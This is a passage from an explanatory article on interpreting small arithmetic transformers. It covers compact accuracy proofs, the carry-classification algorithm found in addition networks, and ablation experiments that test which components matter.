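The second approach works because the network's output is a weighted average of contributions from the numbers it reads, so if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them. The third approach uses more of the explanation, and its proof assumes the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out.

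The guarantees are lower because the proofs leave more of the networks' behavior unverified, not because the networks make more errors. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations, since a more accurate explanation of a network allows a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof.

A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on nearly 5% of inputs, which could include every near miss in a suite. The study of the weights is more helpful because it showed that the copying step was unreliable for numbers up to about 6, which matters mainly when all four numbers are that small. Only about one input in 7,000 meets this condition, so random tests would seldom include one, but an evaluator who knows about the weakness can write as many as needed.

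The method has so far worked only on very simple networks with a single attention head and none of the feed-forward layers found in ordinary transformers. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network separately, the worst-case errors multiplied until the guarantee was useless, although the actual errors were small. They expect this to be a major obstacle for larger networks.

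### Proving the algorithm and testing the network

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 transformers, each with around 10 million parameters, to add or subtract numbers of 5 to 15 digits. In the accurate networks, they found a method for addition that works from left to right. It first labels each column 0 if it can't carry, 1 if it must, and U, for uncertain, if its digits sum to 9.

To find the carry out of a column, the method uses that column's class if it is 0 or 1. If the class is U (uncertain), the method uses the class of the nearest column to the right that isn't U. The units column can't be U, because nothing carries into it. In 555 + 448, the classes from left to right are U, U and 1, so the carry out of the hundreds column is 1 and the answer, 1003, begins with 1.

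This algorithm is exact for numbers of any length, but the claim that the networks use it rests on experiments, not on a proof about their weights. An automated search found the necessary parts in all 27 accurate networks that could add, and Quirke and colleagues studied four networks in more depth. When they changed the activity that represented the deciding carry, only the answer digit that depended on it changed. Control changes that left the carry the same did not have this effect.

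Researchers tested whether the components they had identified in a five-digit adder were enough to preserve its accuracy. They kept those 48 of the 152 components and replaced the activity of the others with averages. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, whereas keeping a random set of 48 components preserved none. When they used a harsher replacement, activity taken from other sums, the network with the 48 identified components kept only 62%. The identified components therefore account for most of what the network does, but the rest might still matter on near misses.

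These interventions can be used on networks far too large for exhaustive tests or compact proofs. A successful one is evidence that the network uses a quantity such as the carry, at least on the sums tested. A failed one is harder to interpret, because it may have changed only some of the components involved. In a network that both added and subtracted, Quirke and colleagues found a group of attention heads that delivered the borrow, the subtraction counterpart of a carry. Changing the whole group changed the answer digit every time, but changing any one head did almost nothing. Dalton's attempts to flip carries in Olmo may have failed for the same reason.
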